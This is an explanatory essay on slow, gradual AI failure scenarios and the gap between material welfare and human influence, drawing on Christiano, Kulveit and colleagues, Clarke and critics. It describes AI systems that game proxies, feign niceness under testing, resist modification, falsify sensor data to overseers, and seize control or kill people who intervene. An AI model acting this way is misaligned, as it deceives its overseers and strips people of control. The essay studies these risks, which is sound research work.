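# Material comfort and lost influence in slow AI failure scenarios

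## Slow failure, and the difference between living well and having influence

A slow failure is a catastrophe in which humans lose control to artificial intelligence (AI) gradually, with no single decisive event. Over years, companies, governments and private people pass more and more decisions to AI systems, usually for sensible reasons, until people can no longer steer their society. In some versions, people stay fed and housed and many of them grow richer. These versions are hard to judge because the usual economic statistics would look healthy.

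In the influential essay *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought that real AI failure would probably look different from the stereotype of a sudden takeover, in which a powerful, malicious system surprises its makers and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. Unlike a takeover, a slow failure may have no date or attacker, since each step can pass for ordinary business.

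A bank might give its loan decisions to an AI system because this reduces both costs and defaults. A rival that keeps its loan officers then has to charge more, and loses customers. The regulator cannot check millions of automated decisions by hand, so it buys an AI system too, and the minister in charge of the regulator reads briefings that another system drafted. Nobody planned this outcome, but a person whom the bank turns down may find no human who can explain or reverse the decision, and a parliament that wants to change how banks lend may no longer employ anyone who understands how they do it.

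In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that AI offers a more competitive substitute for people in paid work, decision-making, art and even companionship, and that those who refuse the substitute lose out to those who accept it. The pressure also spreads from one part of society to another. A company that profits from replacing its staff can spend some of the profit on shaping laws and public opinion, so the next replacement meets less resistance. They therefore doubt that voters or governments would simply notice the process and stop it. Their case rests on reasoning about incentives, and they labelled the version published at a leading machine-learning conference a position paper, so it is best read as an argument to test.

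### Alignment and proxies

An AI system is aligned when its behaviour serves the intentions of the people who build or use it. In most takeover stories, aligning the system would remove the danger. Slow failure is harder to fix, because every system in the bank example could be perfectly aligned with its owner and the applicant and the parliament would be no better off. Kulveit and colleagues state that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough. They also call an economy or a state aligned to the extent that it broadly produces what people prefer. Economies and states stay aligned partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because none has so far been able to run without human work and thought. AI could remove that need for human work and thought even while people continue to vote and shop.

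A proxy is a measurable stand-in for a goal. For example, a call centre manager wants callers' problems solved but can't listen to every conversation, so the manager counts calls closed per hour. This works for a while, because staff who are good at solving problems do close more calls. Then pay comes to depend on the count, and some staff discover that transferring difficult callers or cutting them off closes calls faster than helping them. The count rises while callers ring back angrier than before. This can happen without anyone being especially dishonest, as long as the manager keeps rewarding whatever habits raise the count.

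Machine learning, the method behind modern AI, applies the same sort of selection on a far larger scale. A training procedure tries huge numbers of strategies and keeps the ones that score well. Christiano expected this to widen the gap between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. His examples included reducing reported crime versus preventing crime, and increasing someone's wealth on paper versus increasing their effective control over resources. The crime example concerns a false number, but the wealth example need not, because a person's money may be real and buy real comforts while giving them no say in anything that matters.

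### Measured welfare, real welfare and influence

Stories of slow failure often blur the differences between measured welfare, real welfare and influence. Measured welfare is how well people are doing according to indicators such as income, reported satisfaction or recorded crime. Real welfare is how well people's lives actually go for them, whether or not the indicators reflect it. Influence is people's ability, alone or together, to change what happens to them and to their society. "Power" here means the same as influence, and "disempowerment" means losing it, whether or not welfare also falls.

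A prisoner who moves from a filthy jail to a humane one, with good food, a library and a doctor who comes when called, is really better off. But the prisoner still has almost no influence, and cannot leave, change the rules or stop the governor from ordering a transfer back next week. Philosophers disagree about whether running one's own life is part of living well, and so about whether a life in prison can go well at all. Even someone who thinks it cannot should grant that the new prison is better than the old one and that the improvement brought no power with it, which is enough to distinguish living well from having influence.

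Suppose a poor village governs itself. The villagers settle disputes at an open meeting, share water by rules they wrote, and can dismiss the headman. When a drought halves the harvest, people go hungry, as any competent survey would record, but they keep all their authority over the village. Influence is always over something in particular. These villagers control their water rules, but not the rain or the price of grain. They also hold most of their influence jointly, since the meeting can outvote any one of them. So when a writer says that humanity will lose influence, it is fair to ask whose influence the writer means and what it is over.

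The third case is a city where the police chief's job depends on the crime figures. Officers start turning away people who come to report crimes. Recorded burglary drops by a third although there are as many burglaries as before, so measured welfare improves while real welfare stays the same. If burglary then rises just as fast as the officers suppress reports of it, the published figure stays level while real welfare falls. Christiano imagined that automated law enforcement might end up suppressing complaints, among other things.

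Residents in the city case do lose some influence, though. A complaint to the police is one of the few ways an ordinary resident can make the state act, so an officer who refuses to record one takes away that influence as well as making the statistics less accurate. If only the counting rules changed, and officers still heard and followed up every complaint, the figures would look better but residents would lose no influence. A slow failure could include both kinds of change. Refusing complaints is worse, because it takes away people's means of showing that the figures are wrong.

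Kulveit and colleagues define being disempowered as being unable to "meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", which fits this scheme if "command" is read strictly. A household living on a generous allowance consumes resources, but whether it commands them depends on what its members could do if someone proposed cutting the allowance.

It is unsafe to infer that people are still in control because they are comfortable, or that they must be miserable because they have lost control. The first inference is tempting because inventions from fire to antibiotics have on the whole made lives healthier and more comfortable, as *Gradual disempowerment*, an article by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out. The article adds that this trend might not continue. Kulveit and colleagues offer a reason to expect a break, which is that institutions have looked after people because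 they needed people to take part. If that is right, the long record of rising comfort comes from a period in which institutions had that need, and is weak evidence about a period in which they do not. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a possible stage of relative disempowerment, in which people lose their share of influence while staying well off. They distinguish this from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms.

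### An old picture and a current dispute

The idea of well-kept, powerless humans is much older than AI research. On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter signed "Cellarius", the pseudonym of the English writer Samuel Butler. *Darwin Among the Machines* applies the theory of evolution, half in jest, to clocks and steam engines, and concludes that man will become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". Butler thought people would "probably" be "better off" in this state than in their wild one. The machines would treat them kindly because they would need humans to build, feed and repair them, though Butler noted that this dependence would last only until machines could reproduce on their own. He nevertheless called for "war to the death" against every machine, and added that if readers thought this impossible, their servitude had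 already begun and they were "acquiescent in our bondage". The letter is satire rather than a forecast, but Butler fully accepted the gain in welfare and still called the result slavery. People who worry about slow failure today are often in much the same position.

People are again seriously comparing future humans to pets. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a 25 November 2026 news report that Elon Musk had again said humans will become "like pet Labradors" once superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrives.

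A month earlier the subject had reached a general audience. On 19 October 2026 the American broadcaster CBS ran a long report on gradual disempowerment, *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*, which opens with the stream of new digital assistants from Meta, Google and OpenAI. Researchers told CBS that the time to prepare is now, and one called gradual disempowerment "a civilization-scale problem". *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that one of the people CBS interviewed was Jay Chooi, whose company Robocurve evaluates the role of robots in workplaces. Gradual disempowerment is Chooi's top worry, and Chooi thinks many people feel powerless about it because solving it would take an effort from the whole of society. The opinions of people who already work on the problem or close to it are good evidence that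 the worry has spread, but much weaker evidence of how likely the outcome is.

Landymore also groups together students who let a chatbot do their homework, walkers who followed an AI's directions and got stuck on a dangerous mountain, and an economy in which any firm that keeps human staff goes out of business. These cases differ in an important way, because a walker can buy a map next time, while a single firm in that economy cannot go back to human staff and survive. People lose influence by delegating a decision only when they can no longer take it back, whether because they have lost the skill, because competitors would ruin anyone who tried, or because the system would not comply. Mowshowitz makes a similar point against loose talk of surrender, remarking that he hands decisions to an AI coding tool all the time.

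Some people in the industry go further and expect, or even want, a final transfer of control to AI. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports a conversation with an engineer at a large AI company who foresaw permanent rule by a hopefully benevolent AI. He did not prefer this outcome, but he could see no other and thought it better than everyone dying. Teslo writes that the idea, known as "handover", would turn people into "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation they do not direct. Handover differs from slow failure in that somebody chooses it, but people could end up in the same condition.

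It is unclear how many people hold this view. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports handover. But Teslo had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before writing, so I would not rely on the estimate.

The estimate also contrasts with a public denial in late November by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Mowshowitz finds the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements, while Williams thinks Amodei's own writing and franker remarks by other Anthropic leaders suggest the opposite. Mowshowitz says most AI companies have no better plan than handover, even though they know people do not want it.

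People who work on AI trade estimates of "p(doom)", the probability of doom, but sources define the term differently, which makes slow failure harder to discuss. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains it as a best guess at the chance of an existential catastrophe or doomsday scenario, while Teslo explains it as the chance of human extinction. An existential catastrophe, in the usual definition, is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, whether or not anyone dies, so estimates under the two definitions can differ widely. Suppose someone gives extinction a 5 per cent chance and a comfortable, permanent loss of control a further 40 per cent. That person's p(doom) is 5 per cent under Teslo's definition and 45 per cent under Axios', provided that the comfortable outcome counts as an existential catastrophe, which is disputed.

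Judging such a scenario therefore requires answering six questions in order, because the later answers depend on the earlier ones.

1. What does the author claim about welfare, and what about influence? Many writers state one and leave the reader to guess the other. "People grow richer" is a claim about measured welfare until the author adds something about how their lives go.
2. How would one measure each? A useful indicator of influence has to be capable of falling while incomes rise. Otherwise it is one more indicator of welfare.
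3. Would the comfort last? Butler's humans were safe for as long as the machines needed them, and a scenario without that need has to supply some other reason for the kindness to continue.
4. What do the living lose, if others provide for them but they are not in charge? The prisoner in the humane jail has lost something, and people disagree about whether it is a part of welfare or a separate good.
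5. What does the future lose? One generation might live pleasantly and still leave its descendants no way to choose anything different.
6. How urgent is it? A loss that people could reverse twenty years later calls for less haste than one that becomes permanent before they have agreed that it is happening.

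## What the 2019 story says about people's welfare

Christiano published *What failure looks like* on 17 March 2019 on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers post their work. The essay is gloomier and vaguer than the story people may remember, in which everyone gets rich and nobody is in charge. Christiano wrote at length about how people lose influence but gave only a few sentences to how well they live, and those sentences do not all support the same conclusion.

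Christiano assumed that companies and governments would put AI to work across most of society before anything went badly wrong. He also assumed that researchers would not have solved intent alignment, his term for getting an AI system to try to do what its operators want. Part I, "going out with a whimper", is about chasing goals that are easy to measure. Part II, "going out with a bang", is about AI systems that seek influence for themselves.

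### What trial and error can reach

Christiano's opening example is a campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice. The campaigner can try many messages, see which ones work and send more of those, without knowing why they work. A friend who wants to help Bob decide whether Alice would build the kind of society he wants can't rely on trial and error, because the result of each attempt might take twenty years to arrive. Christiano concluded that to help Bob, the friend has to understand what they are doing and why it will turn out well.

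Machine learning makes the campaigner's method far more powerful but helps the friend much less. Tobias Baumann, an early commenter, objected that human organisations already pursue whatever they can measure, and that a generally intelligent machine should be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure. Christiano replied that "ML" largely refers to techniques that try many things and repeat what works, and he agreed that AI need not always favour easy goals. Part I is therefore a forecast about one way of building AI, and it would be wrong if developers learned to train systems towards goals that nobody can score.

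Christiano listed five pairs of goals, each with one easy to measure and one hard. Besides the pairs about crime and wealth, he contrasted persuading someone with helping them find out what is true, reducing their feeling of uncertainty with adding to their knowledge, and improving their reported life satisfaction with helping them live a good life.

The contrast between reported life satisfaction and living well makes it hard to read the 2019 story as simply a comfortable one. If AI systems learn to raise reported satisfaction, a survey that finds record contentment no longer shows that people live well. Their lives may have improved, or the assistant that runs the survey may have learned to ask its questions when people are likely to give higher ratings, such as just after a compliment.

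Wealth on paper may be real money that buys comfort without control, or the money may not exist. A shareholder with real money but no say over the companies she partly owns has lost influence and kept her comforts. A retired teacher may see the balance in her investment account triple, then learn when she tries to withdraw the money that the fund was a fraud and she was never better off.

### How the proxies come apart

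Christiano followed the same process through four institutions, and people fare differently in each.

Profit is a proxy for how well corporations serve customers, and it works as long as helping people is the best way to make money. Christiano thought profit would eventually come mostly from "manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft". Investors would own shares in these increasingly profitable companies and would sometimes try to use the proceeds to affect the world, but they would end up surrounded by advisers who manipulate them into believing they had succeeded.

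Law enforcement agencies would reduce complaints and increase people's reported sense of security, eventually by hiding their own failures, suppressing complaints, and coercing and manipulating citizens. Legislators would pass laws that seem to address real problems. The easiest way to keep up that appearance is to weaken people's ability to perceive problems and to supply convincing stories about where the world is going.

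A deceived investor may still live very comfortably, but a person whom a company has robbed or the police have coerced is worse off, whatever the national accounts show. In Christiano's story, the ordinary economy eventually turns to theft and extortion, which directly harm people's welfare. These harms need not cancel the gains, since somebody who loses a tenth of an income that has tripled is still much richer than before. But Christiano gave no amounts, so the essay does not settle whether people are better off overall.

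CompStat, a system American police departments use to track crime, shows how a proxy can exaggerate an improvement. *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) describes the system, which influences officers' promotion and pay. Cities at first became much safer, but officers then began to under-report crimes and to target people of the same race and age as known offenders, which substantially harmed some of the people they ignored or targeted. In New York one year, reported crime had fallen by 80 per cent, but officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40 per cent. Clarke took these figures from a podcast, so they are rough. Even a 40 per cent fall is very large, but other successful reforms began at about the same time, and Clarke thought it plausible that chasing the figures left cities less safe than they would otherwise have been. A statistic can exaggerate a real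 gain for years and then start to conceal a loss, and residents who see only the published number cannot tell when this happens.

### "Richer for a while"

The story's reputation for describing a comfortable future comes from the sentence "People really will be getting richer for a while." "Really" means the wealth is not just on paper, and "for a while" limits how long the gains last. Christiano was explaining why educated people would disagree in good faith about whether things were going well. He wrote that the loss of control would at first look much like corporate lobbying or ordinary corruption, and that one could reasonably argue the AI systems' purposes were no worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials.

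Just before this, he had written that appearing prosperous is itself one of the easily measured goals that the whole system pursues. Together, the two remarks imply that people's wealth and welfare grow at first, and the indicators rise as a result. Later, the indicators stay high because so many AI systems work to keep them high, so they no longer show whether people are still doing well. People lose influence throughout.

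Christiano expected people to fight back. For a time they would notice each failure, improve the proxy and ban the worst abuses. As the system grew more complex, repairing it would become too hard for human reasoning and would require trial and error, which would again be aimed at something measurable. Many ordinary people would sense that something had gone wrong and push for reform without knowing what to aim for. A state that seriously slowed down would fall behind its rivals economically and militarily.

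In Part I of Christiano's story, "You get what you measure", people can get what is measured without getting what they want. A call centre that cuts off difficult callers, for example, delivers exactly what its manager measures, while the callers get nothing. The title is commonly misread to mean that people get what they want and lose only power. Early readers misread the essay in both directions. One summary described people's lives becoming miserable while the statistics looked excellent. Another reader pictured everyone alive leading a great life with little control over the future, then described this picture to roughly six people interested in AI safety, none of whom shared it. Christiano later said that AI would probably increase people's absolute wealth as long as open conflict did not break out. This supports the cheerful reading with respect to money, but is little evidence about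 the manipulation.

### Part II, and how long Part I lasts

People fare worse in Part II. Training keeps whichever systems score well, and a system that wants influence has a strong reason to score well because good scores earn it more trust and work. Testing for niceness doesn't solve this, since an influence-seeking system can learn to seem nice. Early on, such systems would provide useful services, give sensible advice and try to make people happy, so some of the comfort in the story comes from systems that provide it only while doing so benefits them. They would stop cooperating once society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together, and this would probably happen during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. It could also happen quietly, with military leaders giving an order that no system carries out.

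The journalist Dylan Matthews, writing in Vox, took Part I to mean human irrelevance rather than extinction. In the comments under Christiano's essay, Carl Shulman complained that its phrasing led readers to think robot armies would never seize the world. Christiano granted that he had miscommunicated the end state, and that "lots of obvious destruction", his phrase for the result of Part II, was an understatement. He defended a milder picture for Part I, in which developers could probably prevent killing by fairly simple means, such as training systems to act in ways that lead to videos people rate as acceptable. He thought the videos would still look fine after things had gone badly wrong, and that seeing the problem would require understanding facts beyond human comprehension.

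He then conceded that Part I was misleading in a way that matters more for judging the comfort, because it could be "pretty brief" to an onlooker. He expected possibly catastrophic AI to arrive only shortly before an explosion in technological growth, with a robot takeover soon after, perhaps about a year later. He had concentrated on Part I because it covered the last moments when people could still have changed the outcome. Shulman thought even that was too stable. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would quickly use it to undo the damage, and that people who had lost the power to undo it would go on to lose nearly everything.

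The 2019 essay does not predict that people will live for generations in prosperity but without power, so it is the wrong source to cite for that prediction. Its author's median expectation was that people would solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe.

### Two later pictures from 2021

Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) describes people's lives in far more detail. He chose a case in which society handles AI more competently than he expected, but alignment is harder and the outcome is worse. Automated factories build other automated factories, and soon humans can judge them only by results. Early on, a financial adviser puts a client into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors. People respond by punishing systems for any fraud that comes to light later, and by adding more cameras, audits and independent checks. These fixes work.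 Builders put up huge numbers of beautiful homes, and people become healthier and happier "in every way they can measure".

Much of this welfare is clearly real, because the checks catch crude tricks. The 2019 economy comes to involve theft and extortion, whereas the machines in this story avoid any harm that might ever be reported. But their only aim is that nobody reports trouble, and other machines built the sensors. Watchdog systems keep issuing warnings until people can't tell true ones from false ones and stop responding to either. Then the machines seize the sensors and data centres, replace the incoming data with images of perfect news, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. People end up "either dead or totally disempowered". Christiano centred the story on a span of about three years, which he considered a bit fast.

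The same year, Daniel Filan interviewed Christiano for AXRP, a podcast about existential risk from AI, and asked what the world would look like after people had lost control. Christiano compared humanity to a very rich person who has a fortune on paper and gives orders that are never quite carried out. This person doesn't know whom to talk to, can't find out what is going on and can't hold anyone accountable. Christiano called this his default picture. He also said that AI systems would by then run most of the militaries that mattered, and that humans would be a tiny minority that could be crushed fairly easily.

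The 2019 story is peaceful because Christiano did not expect people to resist much. He thought that if they were really unhappy with the machines and tried to switch them off, the result might be violent conflict or mass manipulation, so their comfort depends on their not resisting. When asked how bad a complete failure of alignment would be, he estimated that humanity would lose close to 100 per cent of its potential, though the outcome would probably not be literally as bad as a barren Earth.

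### When the loss becomes permanent

Clarke noted that the machines in Part I do not directly cause human extinction, so the story amounts to an existential catastrophe only if people get stuck in a worse world than they could have had. Part I does not explain why that would happen, and Clarke proposed five reasons why it might.

- Anyone who gives up AI loses ground to rivals who keep it, even if everyone would gain from stopping together.
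- People who profit from the systems lobby against restrictions.
- There is genuine doubt about whether anything is wrong.
- Society comes to depend on the systems, and people stop learning the skills they would need to replace them.
- The AI systems oppose attempts to change them, because the change would lower their scores.

Clarke thought it was the last two that could turn a long delay into a permanent loss, and Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, agreed in the comments that these two mattered most. But comfort does harm by adding to the doubt about whether anything is wrong. Those who think the world is fine can point to rising health, income and satisfaction, while those who disagree may have only a vague sense that life could be better. Both real improvements and false statistics make it harder for them to persuade anyone.

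Clarke's closest historical parallel was the colonisation of New Zealand. Māori tribes sold land to the British for guns and metal tools, and each tribe had good reason to, since tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars. Trade at first made Māori better off in absolute terms, and around 540 chiefs signed the Māori translation of the Treaty of Waitangi. Once the British had established themselves, they broke agreements about land, confiscated more of it and went to war. The case shows that a people can gain materially from the same exchanges through which they lose their future, and that the gains may not last. But it is only one case, chosen because it resembles the story, and Clarke suggested that someone look for cases in which the same pressures did not lead to permanent loss.

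On how bad the permanent world would be, Clarke listed four possibilities:

1. Humans slowly go extinct, as insects do in our world.
2. Disease and ageing are gone, but people have no real freedom and spend their lives in addictive, unrewarding virtual worlds.
3. Life is better than today, and humans keep some influence, but can use only 1 per cent of the resources in space that they might have had.
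4. Life is much better than today, because people corrected the proxies along the way, though they still miss part of what they could have had in space.

Clarke guessed that Christiano had the third in mind, but saw no clear reason why it should be the likeliest.

Donald Hobson, commenting on Clarke's post, thought any final state better than extinction was unlikely. He argued that almost any measurable goal, pursued hard enough, is best achieved in a universe with no people, so humans would survive only if some machine deliberately aimed for that. He allowed that decades might pass first. The same disagreement came up later under a short summary of Christiano's essay, where a reader pointed out that once machines are taking the Solar System apart, humanity will remain only if something intentionally maintains it. The summary's author replied that Part I systems might leave people alone because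 they pursue crude versions of what people want, whereas Part II systems have arbitrary goals and no such reason to spare them. After further discussion, the summary's author found extinction in Part I somewhat less far-fetched, and still thought people had very little chance of ever controlling their future.

### Early doubts

Several critics wondered whether Part I was a catastrophe at all. In *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, the LessWrong writer grue_slinky raised three objections but considered none of them decisive. The first was that people try a new method too widely, notice that the answers are silly, and stop. The example was George Dantzig, who invented a powerful method for solving optimisation problems in the late 1940s. Dantzig used it to plan his diet and told his wife to serve whatever the computer recommended. It recommended 500 gallons of vinegar. After he removed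 vinegar from the list, it recommended 200 bouillon cubes a day, and after a few more attempts he settled for a common-sense diet.

Dantzig noticed the problem because he knew what a sensible dinner looks like, but Christiano was worried about questions for which no human would recognise a sensible answer, such as whether an incomprehensible factory is well designed. One reply to the critique added that Part I assumes that AI does the vast majority of the economy's work, perhaps more than 90 per cent, and that this has almost no historical precedent. That is a fair answer, but it also means that history can do little to confirm the story. The critique also objected that there was little sign of the problem yet, and defenders pointed to biased algorithms as an early case, since nobody can measure fairness. Its remaining objection was that measurability is only one of many ways in which machines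 and people differ.

The economist Robin Hanson made a different criticism in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019). Economists have long studied what happens when someone (the principal) pays someone else (the agent) to act for them and cannot see everything the agent does. The agent can then take a little extra, which economists call agency rent. Hanson argued that these losses should grow roughly in line with the benefits, so people who get twice as much from AI might also lose twice as much and still come out ahead. Economic models usually assume perfectly rational agents, yet they find only modest losses. Hanson suggested that a twelve-year-old monarch is probably better off with clever advisers than with stupid ones.

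Christiano replied that the models also assume a perfectly rational principal, which makes them a poor guide to people employing machines far cleverer than themselves. He argued that the child monarch gets into trouble when a neighbouring king gets cleverer advisers. The child then has to leave more and more decisions to its own advisers to keep up, and loses influence with each one. This is a good reply about influence, but it leaves much of Hanson's point about welfare unanswered, because the child may still live in a palace. Hanson had taken Christiano to predict that AI would leave people worse off in absolute terms, but Christiano's main concern was their share of influence over the long-run future, which can shrink towards nothing while their incomes rise.

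Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined the dispute in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020). They found that the economic models rarely cover agents more intelligent than their principals, and that results often change when the assumptions do. They thought agency rents could still explain how AI systems accumulate wealth, but that the greatest losses would come later, from what the systems did with it. The literature Hanson cited therefore gives some reason to doubt that clever agents would impoverish the people they work for, but much less reason to think those people would stay in charge.

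Another objection is that a system able to quietly discredit every survey of police failure must understand the world very well, so it could presumably grasp a vague instruction such as "keep people safe". Christiano agreed that the system would know what it was doing, but argued that the people choosing between systems would not know this and could select only for results they could check. Shah expected people to use increasingly capable AI to improve their own reasoning and so solve Part I more or less by default. Christiano accepted that AI could improve human reasoning and benefit people enormously, but thought that AI systems would gain from the same advances, so human reasoning could become much better and still lose ground to AI.

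## How later accounts describe prosperous people without power

Later writers have filled in many of the details about people's lives that *What failure looks like* left open. Most accept that people could be both rich and powerless, but they disagree about who would hold power instead and whether the wealth would last.

### The argument from lost leverage

Kulveit and colleagues use coffee to show how an economy can give people much of what they want without anyone planning it. A customer in a rich city can buy coffee on almost any street. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply it mostly for the money, and the customer can pay because somebody else wants the customer's work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP), and pay for work has made up about 60 per cent of GDP for over a century. People's wants therefore drive most of the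 economy's production, and their work accounts for most of it.

Governments also need people. They depend largely on taxes from people's earnings, recruit soldiers and police from the population, and rely on officials who can question or quietly ignore orders. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need helped bring about public schooling and wider political rights. Even a dictator needs guards and can't safely treat their families too badly. Leverage is the influence people have because others need their work, taxes, military service or consent. It is easy to overlook because it can protect people who never strike or protest. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that leverage restrains governments more than elections do, and they point out that nobody has ever seen a society without it.

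Later accounts extend the argument to culture, meaning beliefs, customs and art. Customs need people to pass them on, so a custom that ruins the communities practising it tends to die out with them. This loosely limits how harmful customs can become.

AI could remove all of these needs. A government that once drew most of its revenue from taxes on wages might come to get nearly all of it from a few AI companies, and replace its tax inspectors and most of its soldiers with machines. A general strike would then barely affect it, even though citizens still had the legal right to strike and no AI system had tried to take anything from them. Firms and ministries would just have kept buying whatever worked better. Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, considers the argument even stronger than Kulveit and colleagues do, and says it does not require AI systems to be misaligned,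 disobey anyone, revolt or conspire.

The government could tax the AI companies and pay everyone an allowance. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would replace people's income while weakening them further. A government funded by its citizens' taxes depends on them, but the allowance would make citizens depend on the government. Even a generous allowance would give the state leverage over the people who receive it.

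It is less clear how much of people's good treatment comes from their leverage. Kulveit and colleagues write that institutions have stayed aligned with human interests "only because" they needed people to take part. L Rudolf L (2024) makes a weaker claim in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do.) He gives three reasons why states came to care more about their citizens over the past few centuries: moral ideas changed after the Enlightenment, societies became rich enough to help the poor, and states needed educated, prosperous citizens to compete. He expects AI to remove the need for such citizens, make societies far richer, and affect moral ideas in complicated ways. On that view, people without leverage might still live well, but only if someone chose to be kind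 to them.

People also need more than usefulness to have power. Feudal lords needed their peasants, but L Rudolf L notes that the lords' incentive was to take as much as they could without the peasants dying. Peasants had few safe ways to refuse. Workers today can strike or resign, so the need for their labour gives them much more influence. L Rudolf L thinks that people whom nobody needs might face better incentives than peasants did, because nobody would gain by exploiting them. The need for human labour has probably limited how badly rulers treat their subjects, but it has often still allowed very harsh treatment. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that states which relied on people have still seized their property, revoked their rights and committed genocide.

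History gives the argument some support. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) borrows an example from research on competition between states. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of charioteers could fight with it, and that elite dominated. Iron could arm a significant part of the population, and once armies of foot soldiers had it, power spread and economic inequality fell. In both cases, the people the army needed gained power. But these changes are far too coarse to show how quickly people would lose their standing once nobody needed them, and Drago and Laine acknowledge that cultures and institutions have a lot of inertia.

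The economist Tyler Cowen, whose response Mowshowitz quotes at length, asked when humans were ever in control. He added that any single person already has almost no bargaining power against a united society, but societies hardly ever unite against one person. He saw no reason why AI systems would either, and expected them to keep one another in check. Mowshowitz replied that the argument does not depend on AI systems uniting. People have never steered history as a single body, but anyone who wanted power has needed the cooperation of a great many of them. Each person gets a little protection from this, just as each baker in a city is a little safer because the city has never been able to do without bakers, even though it could do without any one of them.

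### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Suppose an economy produces 100 units of goods a year and people decide how to spend 70 of them. A generation later it produces 10,000 units and people decide how to spend 210. They are three times as rich, but their share has fallen from 70 per cent to about 2 per cent. This is a simple case of relative disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues describe both this and a harsher version, absolute disempowerment, for the economy, culture and the state.

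In the milder economic scenario, the share of GDP that pays for human work gradually approaches zero. People live on investments, government payments or a basic income, and may keep considerable purchasing power. Growth is rapid and the statistics look excellent. But AI systems make more and more of the decisions, and almost all economic activity might eventually serve them, for example by building vast computing centres for calculations that no human understands or wants. Kulveit and colleagues say that even if life stayed as good as it is now, humanity would have lost an enormous amount of potential.

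In the harsher economy, people struggle to afford necessities because AI systems outcompete them for resources such as land and energy, even though the country is still nominally rich. Some pleasures might remain cheap. Kulveit and colleagues mention virtual worlds full of AI characters, and drugs that make it easy to stay in a pleasant state of mind. Someone who can't pay the rent could therefore still say in a survey that life feels good.

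To illustrate a milder outcome for culture, Kulveit and colleagues compare humanity's future with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America today. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists make more elaborate traditional work, digital media have spread cultural knowledge more widely, and ties between tribes have grown stronger. In some ways these cultures are more vibrant than ever, but they are marginal within the states that surround them. Human culture might similarly flourish while AI systems produce most of what people watch, read and learn from, and serve as their colleagues, advisers, therapists and romantic partners. Kulveit and colleagues say this is "not obviously bad in and of itself", but people would be far less able to steer their culture.

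The comparison with Indigenous peoples shows that a culture can produce more while its influence shrinks. It is less reassuring about how people would fare while losing influence, since Indigenous peoples became marginal largely through conquest and the loss of their land. It may also overstate what people could do afterwards. Indigenous groups can sue, vote, publish and bargain in states that humans still run, and they have sometimes won. People on the margins of an AI-run civilisation might have nobody comparable to persuade.

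In the harsher version, culture might change so fast that people can no longer follow it or get anything out of it. Or it might harm them, with AI systems using people as a resource in ideological battles those people barely understand, and producing content attractive enough to override their judgment. Ideologies that ruin their human followers have tended to fail because they run out of followers, but AI systems could keep such ideologies going without them.

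The milder version of the state is appealing because crime falls, petty corruption declines, tax revenue grows and public services improve. People still vote, but the politicians they elect ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. A review board may exist, but it needs more AI to understand what it is reviewing. The systems that predict and prevent crime can predict and prevent protests just as well, so citizens would lose a last resort they have had for thousands of years.

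In the harsher version, the state works only for its own survival and treats citizens as a nuisance or a threat. Its laws may be too complex for anyone to follow without an AI system, and its remaining officials may lose their jobs because human judgment now looks like a security risk.

Absolute disempowerment means material hardship in the economy, mostly manipulation in culture, and tyranny in the state. It is broader than immiseration, which is a fall in real welfare to the point of material hardship, because a person could live under tyranny and still be well fed. The economic discussion also mixes material hardship with lost influence. Kulveit and colleagues count the loss of any meaningful part in economic decisions as a form of absolute disempowerment, and compare people in that position with cattle on an industrial farm, "fed and housed by systems they neither comprehend nor influence".

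They warn that enough disempowerment could make even basic survival impossible, and that human extinction is a plausible result. They do not say that the milder version must turn into the harsher one, or how likely it is to do so.

### A much richer Norway

L Rudolf L focuses on which humans keep power. He argues that talent is currently hard to buy, because a rich person who wants a breakthrough has to find brilliant people, recognise them, and persuade them to work on somebody else's idea. The Wright brothers, who had a bicycle shop, beat Samuel Langley's well-funded project to powered flight. If AI can do all the work, a rich person can run a thousand copies of the best researcher without having to persuade any of them. People who own a lot of capital when this happens keep a permanent advantage, and people who own little lose their main way of catching up.

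He describes three outcomes. In the best case, the world resembles a much richer and more unequal Norway, where AI wealth gives everyone a great standard of living, as oil wealth does now. But ordinary people can hope for success only within their own social circle. Anyone important owes their status to what they did before AGI, or to someone close to them, such as an uncle who was on the technical staff at OpenAI. In a worse case, AI trillionaires form a permanent aristocracy with almost unlimited power. The underclass accepts its position, as most of the feudal underclass did, partly because AI is superhumanly persuasive. In the worst case, humanity goes extinct, possibly because institutions have long put AI power ahead of human prosperity.

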